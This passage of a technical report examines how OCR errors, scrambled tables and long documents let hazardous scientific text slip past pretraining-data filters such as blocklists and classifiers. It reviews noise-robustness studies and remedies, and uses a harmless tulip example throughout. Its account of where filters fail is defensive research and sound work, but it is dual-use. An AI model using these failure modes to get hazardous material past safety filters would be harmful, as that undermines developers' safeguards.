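A neural classifier splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands, instead of matching it against a list of strings. "Tulip" may be a single token, whereas "tu1ip" might become "tu", "1" and "ip". The training data will contain "tulip" many times near words such as "bulb" and "garden", but will rarely contain those three fragments in a row, so they give the classifier little information about the subject.

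The rest of the sentence can often make up for this. If "bulbs", "cold" and "soil" are intact, the classifier still has good evidence that the text is about gardening. As errors accumulate, less of that evidence survives, and the text looks less like what the classifier was trained on. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on journal papers, fluent rewrites and web pages. Its scores on badly garbled text could drift up or down, and nobody has measured which is more common.

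Other OCR errors produce real words, so they can remove a term without leaving odd fragments to suggest that something went wrong. *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Chinese handwriting, in which an OCR engine turned a phrase meaning "The tortoise meditated" into one meaning "Jet black box". The engine probably misread the character for "tortoise" and then read the next one as part of the common word for "jet black".

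OCR errors in a model's training text also affect what it learns. Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on OCR text and the other on a corrected version of it. They then compared the two models' lists of each word's nearest neighbours, the words a model treats as most similar to it. For French, where 6.4% of characters were wrong, the best models agreed on more than 80% of neighbours when the lists covered the nearest 5% of the vocabulary. For German, where 24% of characters were wrong, they reached 80% agreement only when the lists covered the nearest 55%.

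In Todorov and Colavizza's experiments, BERT, a neural model of the same general type as the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, usually diverged more than simpler models based on which words occur together. This is weak evidence against using such models for filtering. They trained on small collections (about 6.6 million characters for English), whereas a developer normally starts from a model pretrained on a huge amount of text. They also measured changes in word similarity, which may not lead to wrong classifications. They conclude from the wider literature that OCR text is often good enough for practical tasks.

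### Studies that found little harm

In 2000, Taghva and colleagues found that OCR errors had very little effect on a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that counts each word as a separate piece of evidence. In 2007, Agarwal and colleagues tested two standard methods, naive Bayes and support vector machines, on text with simulated spelling mistakes and speech-recognition errors. To their surprise, accuracy fell little or not at all even at 40% noise. *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (Apostolova and Kreek, 2018) reviews both results. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (Badamdorj, Ben-Shalom and colleagues, 2020) cites the 40% figure as a reason to think that poor text can still be useful.

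Apostolova and Kreek trained classifiers on deliberately damaged documents and tested them on clean text. They copied faults they had found in company records. At the 50% level, for example, they cut half of the training documents to half their length and mixed irrelevant text into half of them. In half of the categories, they also mislabelled half of the documents and added mislabelled duplicates. These experiments have limited relevance to OCR, because developers train a hazard filter for scanned papers on clean text and run it on damaged text.

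They conclude that fairly high noise has practically no effect on performance, but the individual results are more mixed. For one type of neural network, the trend they report implies that 50% noise lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points on a million Yelp reviews, but by about 31 points on 19,000 newsgroup messages. The finding that a classifier can tolerate imperfect training labels if it has enough examples does seem to carry over, which is mildly reassuring about filters such as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where a language model wrote many of the labels.

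Vinciarelli's experiment is closer to a hazard filter's situation, and its results are less reassuring. Vinciarelli trained support vector machines on clean news articles and tested them on damaged copies. Every test article had copies with simulated OCR errors, and people also wrote out 200 of the articles by hand for a handwriting-recognition program to read. Between about 10% and 50% of the words in the damaged copies were wrong. The loss in performance was acceptable as long as the classifier had to find only 60–70% of the articles in a category. Finding the rest meant accepting articles with weaker evidence, where the errors did more harm.

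A hazard filter has to work in that range. A developer who wants to remove 95% of the hazardous documents can't stop at the easiest two-thirds, so the "acceptable" result is of little use here.

### Studies that found larger losses

In *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), Jiang, D'Souza and colleagues later tested neural models on a harder task. The models had to classify how two marked terms in the abstract of an AI paper were related, for example whether one was a part of the other or a tool for it. The best model was a version of SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers.

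The team added errors by replacing words with real misreadings from a dictionary of about 44,000 entries, which other researchers had compiled from books printed between 1700 and 1922. They made one version with about 18% of the words wrong and another with about 49%. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for their largest dataset, which combined two smaller ones.

| Training text | Clean test | 18% of words wrong | 49% of words wrong |
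|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.3 | 72.8 | 57.4 |
| 18% of words wrong | 78.6 | 77.4 | 69.3 |
| 49% of words wrong | 77.1 | 74.9 | 70.9 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on clean text could be robust to about 10% noise, and at one point they extend this to 20%. They did not test 10%, and at 18% the classifier lost 4 to 7 points across the three datasets, which seems too much to call robust. They also acknowledge that errors drawn from a dictionary may not follow the patterns of a real digitised collection.

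OCR errors also make large language models less accurate, although the evidence comes from question answering. Piryani and colleagues generated about 60,000 questions from historical documents and gave six models either the raw OCR text or a corrected version. In English, the share of responses that contained the right answer was 8% to 15% lower with the raw text, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5 72B, it fell from 60.0% to 54.3%. In French it fell by about 20%, even though the French texts had only about half as many wrong characters. This may be because the French answers were longer, at about three words compared with two, so an error was more likely to prevent an exact match.

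The German results were far worse, with losses of around 60%, but they are hard to interpret. Native speakers rated the German answers only 1.6 out of 5 for correctness on average, and even the supposedly corrected text contained many errors.

These scores probably exaggerate how much the models misunderstood. If a model copies a misspelt name from the passage, its answer doesn't contain the correct string, even if it found the right person. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the English scores fell by only 2–5%. A large model asked whether a passage is about a hazardous subject might therefore do better than the question-answering scores suggest, but Piryani and colleagues did not test classification. The models they used, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, are about two years old.

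### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. A classifier that sorts news articles by subject can use dozens of words, most of which will survive OCR. A classifier that decides how two particular terms are related may depend on a short phrase between them. In a voicemail study described by Vinciarelli, replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones reduced the share of messages whose sender people could identify from 94% to 57%, but people could still identify the subject as well as before.

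Hazard filtering probably falls between these two. Recognising that a paper is about biology should be easy even if the text is poor. Separating hazardous papers from the rest of biology is harder and may depend on a few specific names.

Text length matters for classifiers for the same reason as for blocklists. A full article contains many clues, whereas the sentences in Xu and colleagues' tests averaged fewer than 38 characters. The kind of error also matters, because misreading "tulip" as "turnip" both removes evidence of the real subject and adds evidence of another, which randomly garbled words rarely do.

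Researchers also use the word "noise" for different quantities, so their percentages are not comparable. Jiang and colleagues counted wrong words. If errors were independent and words had five letters, 18% wrong words would correspond to a character error rate of about 4%, and 49% to about 13%. By the same conversion, if "robust to 10% noise" refers to wrong words, it means robust to errors in about 2% of characters. At that rate, a 12-letter term has a 78% chance of containing no errors, compared with 28% if 10% of characters are wrong.

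The effect of OCR errors on a classifier also depends on its training text. In the results from Jiang and colleagues, a classifier trained on clean text scored 23 points lower on the worst text than on clean text, while one trained on the worst text scored only 6 points lower. Results from classifiers trained on noisy text therefore underestimate how much OCR errors would hurt a hazard filter trained on clean papers.

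### Recall on rare documents

Most of these studies report average accuracy or F1, which can hide missed hazardous documents, the most important failure in a hazard filter. If one document in a hundred is hazardous, a filter that flags nothing is still 99% accurate.

The tests by Xu and colleagues most closely match what a filter does, because they involved finding rare items in text from real OCR. Teachers marked which of about 2,060 sentences from Chinese primary school pupils' essays contained a metaphor, a personification or a parallelism (a run of phrases with similar grammar). More than 20 people then copied the sentences by hand and photographed them, and two commercial OCR engines, with noise rates of 3.42% and 6.11%, converted the photographs to text. The table gives the recall of a BERT classifier trained on clean text.

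| Category | Examples in the test | Recall, clean text | Recall, 3.42% noise | Recall, 6.11% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 156 | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.5% |
| Personification | 64 | 82.8% | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| Parallelism | 48 | 75.0% | 64.6% | 60.4% |

Precision changed by less than four points in every case, and it rose slightly for parallelism. On clean text, the classifier found 36 of the 48 examples of parallelism and raised 14 false alarms. On text from the noisier OCR engine, it found 29 and raised 11. Recall fell by almost 15 points, but accuracy, calculated from the published figures, fell only from 98.7% to 98.5%.

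Seven sentences are not much to base a conclusion on, but recall also fell in all three categories, with both OCR engines, when the team repeated the test with RoBERTa, a similar model. Recall may fall more than precision because an OCR error can easily destroy the words that identify a hazardous document but will rarely make a harmless document look hazardous. If so, a hazard filter would also lose more recall than precision, and its developer would not see the problem in the number of false alarms.

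The loss is probably smaller for full scanned papers, which are much longer than school sentences. Recognising a paper's subject also depends less on exact wording than recognising a figure of speech does.

A low classifier threshold also provides some protection. If OCR errors reduced a paper's score from 0.9 to 0.05, the threshold of 0.0105 used in *Deep Ignorance* would still remove it, while a threshold of 0.5 would not. The blocklist has no such margin, because a term either matches or it doesn't. The blocklist is therefore likely to be weaker than the classifier on short texts with moderate errors.

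### Training the classifier on damaged text

The best-tested remedy is to include OCR errors in the classifier's training data. Xu and colleagues had plenty of labelled clean text but no labelled OCR text, so they wrote three programs to add realistic OCR errors to the clean text. The first compared clean text with real OCR output, counted how often each token turned into another, and made random substitutions at the same rates. The second found the words that most influenced the classifier's decision and replaced them with likely misreadings. The third was a neural network trained on about 40,000 pairs of clean and OCR text, which could imitate errors that spread across several characters, as in the tortoise example.

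They then trained the classifier on clean and damaged copies together. The training penalised different outputs for the clean and damaged copies of a sentence, and focused on the sentences whose copies the model still treated most differently. For comparison, the team trained another classifier on text with random insertions, deletions and substitutions. The table shows recall and precision on output from the noisier OCR engine.

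| Category | Clean training: recall / precision | Random edits: recall / precision | Full method: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 79.5% / 88.6% | 84.0% / 86.8% | 86.5% / 87.7% |
| Personification | 73.4% / 82.5% | 75.0% / 84.2% | 73.4% / 92.6% |
| Parallelism | 60.4% / 72.5% | 68.8% / 71.7% | 72.9% / 77.8% |

The full method recovered most or all of the recall lost to OCR errors for metaphor and parallelism, with little change in false alarms (from 11 to 10 in the parallelism test). For personification, it improved precision but found no more examples. Random edits achieved more than half of the gain in recall for metaphor and parallelism, and they need no OCR data, so they look like an easy first step.

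Training on noisy text can hurt performance on clean text when there is little data. On the smallest dataset that Jiang and colleagues used, with about 1,560 labelled relations, training on the noisiest text cut the F1 score on clean text from 79.4 to 64.8. On the combined dataset, which was four times as large, the score fell by only about 3 points. Jiang and colleagues replaced the clean training text with damaged text, whereas Xu and colleagues kept both, which is probably safer.

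This remedy should suit hazard filters well. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* already had tens of thousands of labelled papers, and a developer could render such papers as page images, degrade the images and run its usual OCR model on them. The output would contain the same kinds of errors as the text to be filtered, including fluent ones, so the developer would not need to simulate them. The remedy would not help with documents that the blocklist never passes to the classifier.

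### Approximate matching

A blocklist can recover some of those documents by accepting near-matches, usually measured by edit distance. "Tu1ip" is one edit from "tulip". If each OCR error counts as one edit, the survival formula can be extended so that a 12-letter term matches if it contains no more errors than the rule allows. The table applies this to the abstract that uses two such terms once each.

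| Character error rate | Exact match only | One edit allowed | Two edits allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 78% | 96% |
| 10% | 8% | 43% | 79% |

Real text is often worse than this. Badamdorj and colleagues searched typewritten German documents from the Nazi era that OCR software had read from microfilm scans. Only about 60% of the words in the OCR output were within two edits of the correct word, so even a rule that allowed two edits would have missed the other 40% or so.

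Computing edit distances is also much slower than looking up exact strings. OCR errors add to the work by creating many distinct "words", nearly two million in that collection of about 75,000 page images. Badamdorj and colleagues therefore converted each word into a list of numbers recording which letters occur in which part of it. "Beard" and "bread" contain the same letters, but their lists differ because the "r" is in a different half. In their tests, the method took 11 seconds, while edit distance took 90. It ranked the results almost equally well, with a mean average precision (a score for how near the top the correct matches come) of 81.85% compared with 81.94%.

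A developer cannot tell from that score how many false alarms to expect. A search tool can list the best matches first and let the user judge them, but a blocklist needs a fixed cut-off. Short words are easily confused, since one edit turns "bulb" into "bulk" and two turn "tulip" into "turnip". Longer words are safer, but "apiculture" (beekeeping) is only two edits from "agriculture", so a filter for beekeeping could flag a large share of farming papers. A sensible rule would require exact matches for short terms, allow one or two edits for long ones, and exclude any near-match that is itself an ordinary word, although this last condition would miss OCR errors that produce real words.

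False alarms at this stage do limited harm because the classifier reviews every flagged document. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added only about 0.4% to the computation for training, not counting the one-time work of writing synthetic examples. If approximate matching doubled the number of flagged documents, scoring the extra ones would add roughly another 0.4%.

A simpler option is to skip the blocklist for PDFs and run the classifier on all of them. This would avoid the problem of broken terms, although the classifier would still have to handle OCR errors. If PDFs make up 13.6% of tokens, as in Olmo 3, this might add around 0.7% to training compute, judging by the compute O'Brien and colleagues used to score the 8.42% of web documents that their blocklist flagged. The percentage would be smaller for a larger model, since training would take more compute while the classifier would take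 the same amount.

### Sending poor text to review

A developer could also set aside badly extracted documents and check them another way. None of the studies here measures how many hazardous documents this would catch, and it is hard to choose which documents to check. For example, reviewing every document that scored below 2.5 on Hugging Face's quality grader would mean reviewing about 64% of the collection.

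Combining text quality with subject would narrow the search. If 1% of Hugging Face's 207 million English documents are badly garbled and 5% of those appear to be biology, about 100,000 documents would need checking. At two minutes each, that would take people around 3,500 hours, which a large company could afford, and a language model could do a first pass for much less money. However, a classifier that can't recognise a garbled paper as hazardous may not recognise it as biology either, so it would be more reliable to take the subject from a catalogue record or the journal's name where one exists.

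A language model could correct the text before filtering, but the one relevant test of such correction had mixed results. Piryani and colleagues had Gemma 2 correct 83 English passages and then answer 513 questions about them. The share of answers that matched exactly rose from 9.4% with raw OCR text to 12.3%, compared with 16.8% for text that people had corrected. But the share that contained the right answer somewhere fell from 46.2% to 43.1%. The paper claims an improvement on both measures, but its figures show one only for exact matches. The model may have replaced some damaged words with plausible but wrong ones. If it did that to a technical term, the filter would be even less likely to detect it.

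Running a better OCR model on the original page images is probably a safer use of the same compute, because the model can check its output against the page. Neither approach helps with fluent errors, because quality checks miss them. In those papers, the developer has to rely on the words that OCR read correctly, which is another reason to run the classifier on the whole document.

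## Tables, captions and long documents

A table or caption may contain almost no words that help a classifier identify its subject, even if the extractor got every character right, because the subject is named elsewhere in the paper. A misspelt word in a sentence is usually less of a problem because the words around it help identify the subject. Long documents cause a similar problem to tables because some filters skip part of the text and others score it in chunks, so the text being scored may not include the words that identify the subject. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents solves part of this, but its developers tested it on web text, not PDFs.

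### A table without its subject

Suppose the 1986 tulip paper contains this table, with the caption "Results for the three lots".

| Lot | Weeks in store | Temperature (°C) | Flowered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 91 |
| B | 14 | 7 | 84 |
| C | 16 | 9 | 62 |

Anyone who has read the paper's title will understand the table at once. But the table itself doesn't mention tulips or bulbs, so a blocklist with those words would miss it. A classifier trained on prose would have six words, three letters, nine numbers and a few symbols to go on, and only "flowered" suggests plants.

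Extraction can make this worse. A parser may read down each column in turn, or it may mix the columns up, especially if a heading spans two lines.

| Extraction | Text in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Column by column | Lot A B C Weeks in store 12 14 16 Temperature (°C) 5 7 9 Flowered (%) 91 84 62 |
| Columns mixed | Lot Weeks in Temperature Flowered store (°C) (%) A 12 5 91 B 14 84 C 7 16 62 9 |

Mixing the columns splits the phrase "weeks in store", so a blocklist containing it would no longer match. It also makes it hard to tell which temperature belongs to which lot. But the mixing has little effect on the filter here, because single words mostly stay intact and the words most useful to it were never in the table.

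Captions and lists of quantities can also fail to name their subject. "As in Figure 1, but after 14 weeks" may be the whole caption, and it could belong to almost any paper. "Peat 4 l, sand 1 l, bone meal 50 g" is a potting mix, but a classifier would have to recognise it from three ingredients. Even if a caption names the subject, it may not end up next to its table, and if a filter scores chunks separately, the caption and table can be in different chunks.

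Newer OCR models preserve tables much better. On the table tests that Poznanski and colleagues use, the first release of olmOCR scored 62.3% and olmOCR 2 scored 84.9%, but Dolma 3 still contains the older output. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists dense tables, tables with merged cells, charts and old scans among the things document-reading models still get wrong. OCRia-1's developers generated many of their table and chart pages artificially because long tables are hard to find in real collections and hard to label accurately.

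### What Hugging Face did with tables and charts

For the PDFs that it parsed without OCR, Hugging Face used Docling to locate the tables and rules from PyMuPDF4LLM to extract their contents. Many tables came out with misaligned columns or missing headers. A missing header would be especially bad for a hazard filter, because the header often contains most of a table's words, or all of them, as in the tulip table.

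The team then compared four ways of handling the tables: keeping them as extracted, cleaning up the faulty ones, removing the faulty ones, and removing all tables. It trained a small language model on each version. The model trained without tables scored best. Hugging Face suspected that this was partly because only two of its test tasks required understanding tables, so it chose the second-best option, cleaning up the faulty tables.

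A developer worried about hazards might instead remove every table from PDFs, at least in some subjects, such as biology. This would take out the text that a hazard filter is least able to classify, and these results suggest that it would do little harm to general abilities. But it would also remove a lot of harmless data, and the model might get worse at reading tables.

Charts caused a similar problem, because the text extracted from them was often stray letters, axis labels and numbers unrelated to the surrounding text. Hugging Face filtered this text by the share of characters that are letters. A cut-off of 80% worked best, although all the settings it tried gave similar results. If spaces count as characters, the filter would remove the axis text "Flowering (%) 0 20 40 60 80 100", which is 29% letters, and keep "Bulbs kept in the cold store", which is 82% letters. This rule happens to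 suit a hazard filter, since it keeps wordy labels that a classifier can classify.

Tables also caused errors in GlotLID, the program that identified each document's language. Hugging Face temporarily removed the tables, dropped pages full of symbols, ran GlotLID on each remaining page and averaged the results. Tables probably cause more trouble for a hazard classifier, because a document's subject is much harder to recognise than its language. A few common words, such as "the" and "of" in English, are usually enough to identify a language.

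That last step is an inference, because none of this evidence comes from a hazard filter. The table comparison measured how well models learned from the text, the letter rule removed clutter, and GlotLID identifies languages. No published test seems to compare a hazard filter's recall on tables with its recall on prose.

A developer could still borrow the idea of setting tables aside. A hazard filter might classify a paper more accurately from its prose alone, but if the paper is removed, its tables must be removed too. PDFs that contain only tables would need another method, and general quality filters will not necessarily remove them. Hugging Face's scoring instructions gave one point to basic data tables that had no accompanying explanation, and its spam filter removed only documents that scored below one.

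### Why misread numbers stay wrong

Correcting text after OCR helps much less with numbers than with words. *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (Hemmer, Brachat and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a standard model of error correction. Given the OCR output *o*, a corrector chooses the word *w* that maximizes p(*o* | *w*) × p(*w*). The first term is the probability that OCR would turn *w* into *o*, and the second is how common *w* is. For "tu1ip", only "tulip" scores well on both. For a temperature of "8", the original could have been 8, 3, 5 or 6, and all four are ordinary temperatures.

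To measure the difference, the team simulated a corrector that was given the exact frequency of each word and the exact rate at which OCR confused each pair of characters. It corrected each word without using the rest of the sentence. The team drew a million words from each of five collections, added errors and counted how often the corrector chose the wrong word. It was wrong for 8.4% of the words in receipts and 7.1% in forms, and less often in legal documents, educational texts and handwritten lines. About 25% of the words in the receipts and 14% in the forms contained a digit, compared with less than 2% in the other three. OCR also misread digits more often than other characters. In the OCR data used to set the error rates, the average chance of misreading a digit was 14%, about twice the average for all characters.

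Neural correctors, which use context, reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The best one on average, ByT5, cut the word error rate from 57% to 29% on receipts, from 55% to 28% on forms, and from 54% to 21% on educational texts. Legal documents improved most, from 55% to 10%, but that collection also had far more training text than the others. All the errors were simulated, and none of the five collections was scientific.

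Hemmer and colleagues also found that short numbers in ordinary text, such as single digits and years, can be harder to correct than the long amounts on a receipt. A misread short number is usually another number that people commonly write. Many scientific tables contain columns of short numbers, so these tables may be among the hardest material to repair.

Misreading a "5" as an "8" in a table's temperature value makes little difference to a classifier, since neither digit identifies the subject. The error matters more to a language model that trains on the table, because it would learn the wrong temperature.

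### Can a model learn from a scrambled table?

Tables may not be much of a concern. If extraction has scrambled a table so badly that a classifier can't recognise it, a language model may not be able to learn anything useful from it either.

Work on web pages gives some support for this. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) collected web pages with data tables and converted them to text with three programs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version, mixed with four times as much ordinary web text, and tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables from Wikipedia.

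| Extractor | What it does with tables | Score |
|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | Separates cells with spaces; sometimes merges columns | 11.9 |
| trafilatura | Tries to mark rows and columns; sometimes loses cell contents | 3.7 |
| jusText | Generally removes tables | 1.6 |
| None (no pages selected for tables) | – | 1.1 |

How much a model learned from the same pages therefore depended heavily on the extractor. The best result came from resiliparse, even though it doesn't mark the cells and sometimes runs columns together. Preserving a table's contents seems to matter more than preserving its layout. The test is an imperfect guide to hazards, because it measures how well a model can use a table supplied with the question, not how many facts the model remembers from tables in its training data.

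The argument fails completely for a table that is readable but hard to classify, such as the clean tulip table. A language model may train on the title, methods and table together, and connect the three. A classifier that scores the table's chunk by itself doesn't have the title, so it has less information than the language model.

Tables scrambled in a regular way are another exception. In the column-by-column version of the tulip table, each heading still comes just before its numbers, so the original is easy to reconstruct. *LIFT* (2026) uses a small language model trained specifically to repair tables copied as text from PDFs. The copied text contains the data but almost no information about the structure. A large model could probably reconstruct many such tables without special training, but it is less clear whether it would do so during pretraining.

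The argument is probably right for the remaining tables, those with mixed columns or misread numbers, because the text no longer contains the correct values. But a developer can't tell from a low hazard score whether a table is unreadable or is readable but has its subject named on another page.

### How much of a long document gets a score

The classifiers that Hugging Face trained to grade its PDFs read only the first 2,048 tokens of each document and, if it has more than 10,000 characters, also the last 2,048. Each of these excerpts is about 8,000 characters, so the share of the text they read varies a lot with the document's length.

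| Length in characters | Approximate tokens | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| 5,300 (the median) | 1,325 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 82% |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 68,000 (the 95th percentile) | 17,000 | 24% |
| 400,000 (a long thesis) | 100,000 | 4% |

Quality is often much the same throughout a document, but subject matter varies more. A gardening handbook might begin with roses, cover tulips in a middle chapter and end with an index. A hazard filter that read only the beginning and end would miss the tulip chapter unless the contents page or index mentioned tulips.

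The obvious solution is to score every chunk and remove the document if any chunk exceeds the threshold, as the filter in *Deep Ignorance* does. This covers the whole text, but each extra chunk makes a false alarm more likely. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of removing a harmless document with *n* chunks is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 3% for three chunks and 39% for fifty.

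The *Deep Ignorance* classifier can take in at most 8,192 tokens, so three chunks would cover the 17,000-token document in the table. Fifty chunks of 2,048 tokens would cover the thesis. Smaller chunks make a short hazardous passage easier to detect, but they produce more false alarms and are more likely to separate a table from the text that explains it.

In practice, a filter's mistakes on chunks of the same book are correlated. If the filter targeted tulip growing, a book about daffodils might have dozens of chunks that look slightly like tulip growing, while a book about plumbing would have none. False alarms would therefore be concentrated in long, harmless works on neighbouring subjects, and each one would remove a whole book. In biology, those works would include textbooks and review volumes, which are some of the most useful documents in a corpus.

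A developer could require two flagged chunks before removing a document. On the same assumptions, this would reduce the false-alarm rate for fifty chunks from 39% to 9%, but it would let through a book whose only hazardous chapter fits in one chunk. A stricter threshold for long documents would also miss more hazardous chunks, because keeping the false-alarm rate for fifty chunks at 3% would require the classifier to wrongly flag only 0.06% of harmless chunks.

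Adding the document's title and the nearest caption to each chunk before scoring it might help with tables and would take little extra computing power. None of the studies described here tests this method.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If only one chapter of a book is hazardous, a developer could remove that chapter and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford filtered much smaller units, individual medical tokens, while trying to preserve related knowledge such as biology.

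Their method needed a label for every token, and labelling millions by hand would be impractical, so they started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of text, such as references to drugs. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. About 600 remained after the team discarded those with unreliable descriptions.

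They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then added neighbouring tokens that activated at least one feature, even weakly, and repeated this until there were no more to add. This extends the label from a single word such as "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Running the autoencoder on an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team trained a small classifier on the autoencoder's labels. The classifier combines two language models, one that reads forwards and one backwards, so it can classify each token using the text on both sides. This context is needed to tell, for example, whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-Large, the model behind the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, scored 0.812 on the same task without full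 fine-tuning.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as context, but the loss excludes its predictions of them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it. Suppose a handbook says "Prune roses in March. Keep tulip bulbs cold for 12 weeks. Water ferns weekly." A document filter aimed at tulips has to keep or discard all three sentences, while a token filter can remove only the middle one.

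Only about 23% of the documents in their web corpus had no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but half of the tokens in those were not medical. Document filtering therefore removed a lot of harmless text and still left medical passages in the documents it kept.

To compare the methods fairly, the team trained 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but they lost only a little ability in biology and no measurable ability in more distant subjects. Their free-form answers to everyday medical questions were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

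Token removal was also more resistant to retraining. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the abilities of a model trained with token removal as to restore those of a model that had undergone unlearning. The figure was three times for loss masking and one and a half times for document filtering.

When the team left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became roughly ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the scientific PDFs used in annealing may therefore start too late if the earlier web text covered the same subject.

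The researchers also deliberately worsened the classifier by randomly flipping some of its labels. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less. Lowering the threshold can compensate, but it somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Precise training labels were less important. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked only slightly worse, so a developer who already has labelled papers could use them to train a token filter.

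### Would token filtering work on PDFs?

Rathi and Radford report no test on extracted PDFs. They trained their language models on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. About three-quarters of their classifier's training documents were academic works, which may make it better suited to papers than a classifier trained only on web text, but they give no separate results for tables or for text with extraction errors.

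Token filtering should help most with long documents that are largely harmless, such as handbooks and conference volumes. A false alarm would remove a few words instead of a whole book, so the developer could set a lower threshold. A classifier that reads in both directions should also help with tables, because it can use a caption that comes after the numbers.

The classifier processes 1,024 tokens at a time, or about two pages of text, so most of a paper's tables are too far from its title to be processed with it. The classifier might remove "tulip bulbs" from the prose and leave "12 5 91" in a table several pages later. A document filter that recognised the paper from its abstract would have removed both. OCR errors could also act like the flipped labels in the experiment, although they would not be random. These are inferences from how the method works, but they suggest using both kinds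 of filter. A document filter could remove papers that are clearly about the hazard, and a token filter could then remove hazardous tokens from the rest.

A more basic limitation, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, is that their classifier looks for tokens about a subject, which are not always the tokens that teach a model about it. *Bergson* (2026) describes a software library that takes a more direct approach by tracing a model's abilities back to its training data. Its developers fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the proxy biology papers, and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on the biology benchmark. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the model's loss on the benchmark by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering. In principle, this method could identify an important number in a table even if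 nothing around it looks hazardous. But they tested it only in a small fine-tuning experiment, and tracing every token in a full pretraining corpus would probably take far too much compute.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, object to removing hazardous text because filtering permanently destroys material with legitimate uses. They put a marker before hazardous sentences during a further round of pretraining, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse when it was absent. Users never have access to the marker, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions. On a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the proxy biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average on general subjects and ordinary biology fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training without the marker reduced the proxy score to 1.9% but also cut the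 other average to 47.9%.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with unlearning and refusal training, but not with filtering. Their method leaves the knowledge in the model, so they claim protection only when the developer keeps the weights private. For scientific PDFs, the method would still depend on finding the hazardous passages. It scores each sentence by its similarity to others containing certain keywords, but a table of numbers has no sentences and often lacks the keywords.

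## Whether the text a filter misses teaches a model anything

A model can probably learn from much of the scientific text that a hazard filter misses, because text can be too damaged for a blocklist to match but still readable. It is less certain that enough gets through to matter. PDFs undermine hazard filtering only if four premises hold for the same documents.

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
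| Some hazardous knowledge reaches the model only through PDFs | Inference from how papers are published; no counts |
| Extraction errors make the filter miss part of it | Experiments on other classifiers, not on a hazard filter |
| The missed text is clear enough to learn from | Experiments on text with extraction errors, but not on text that a filter missed |
| Enough gets through to change what the model can do | Experiments that vary the filter, on clean text and fairly small models |

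A paper can do harm only if the filter misses it and its text is clear enough for a model to learn from.

### Copies of the same paper

A paper often exists in several formats, but filtering can leave a PDF as the only source of a fact. Suppose a 1998 paper on storing tulip bulbs is available as XML in an archive, as a web page on the publisher's site, as a preprint and as a scan in a course reader. Before filtering, the scan adds almost nothing. But a filter works best on clean text, so it may remove every copy except the scan.

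Suppose the filter catches 98% of clean papers, treats all clean copies of a paper alike, and catches 80% of scans. Having a scan of a paper in the unfiltered corpus would then raise the chance that the paper's contents stay in after filtering from 2% to 22%.

Deduplication could link the copies, but extraction errors interfere with it. A common method splits each document into short overlapping sequences of words and estimates the share of all distinct sequences in two documents that appear in both. One wrong word changes every sequence that contains it. If the sequences are five words long and a share *w* of the words in the noisy copy are wrong, independently of one another, then a share *s* = (1 − *w*)^5 of the sequences remains unchanged, and the similarity is *s* / (2 − *s*).

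| Wrong words in the noisy copy | Sequences intact | Similarity to the clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% |
| 3% | 86% | 75% |
| 5% | 77% | 63% |
| 10% | 59% | 42% |
| 18% | 37% | 23% |

Dolma 3's PDF deduplication used a similarity threshold of 75%. On these assumptions, it would miss a copy with more than about 3% of its words wrong. The real limit could be higher or lower. Errors tend to cluster, which leaves more sequences intact, and comparing shorter sequences would also raise the limit, to about 14% for single words. But extractors also differ in what they leave out. If one drops tables and references that make up more than a quarter of a paper, the two copies fall below 75% even if no words are misread.

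A developer could instead use each removed paper to search for its other copies, with a much lower cut-off. Unrelated papers share few five-word sequences, so even a 10% cut-off might work. By the same formula, that would find copies with up to 29% of their words wrong. A mistaken match would usually remove only another paper with similar text. This search can't help with the 1986 tulip paper, because no clean copy exists.

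### Damaged enough to miss, clear enough to read

Extraction errors make a text harder to classify and harder to learn from. The worry is text that is damaged enough for a filter to miss but still clear enough for a model to learn from. Two studies of historical texts suggest that such text exists, though neither involved a hazard filter.

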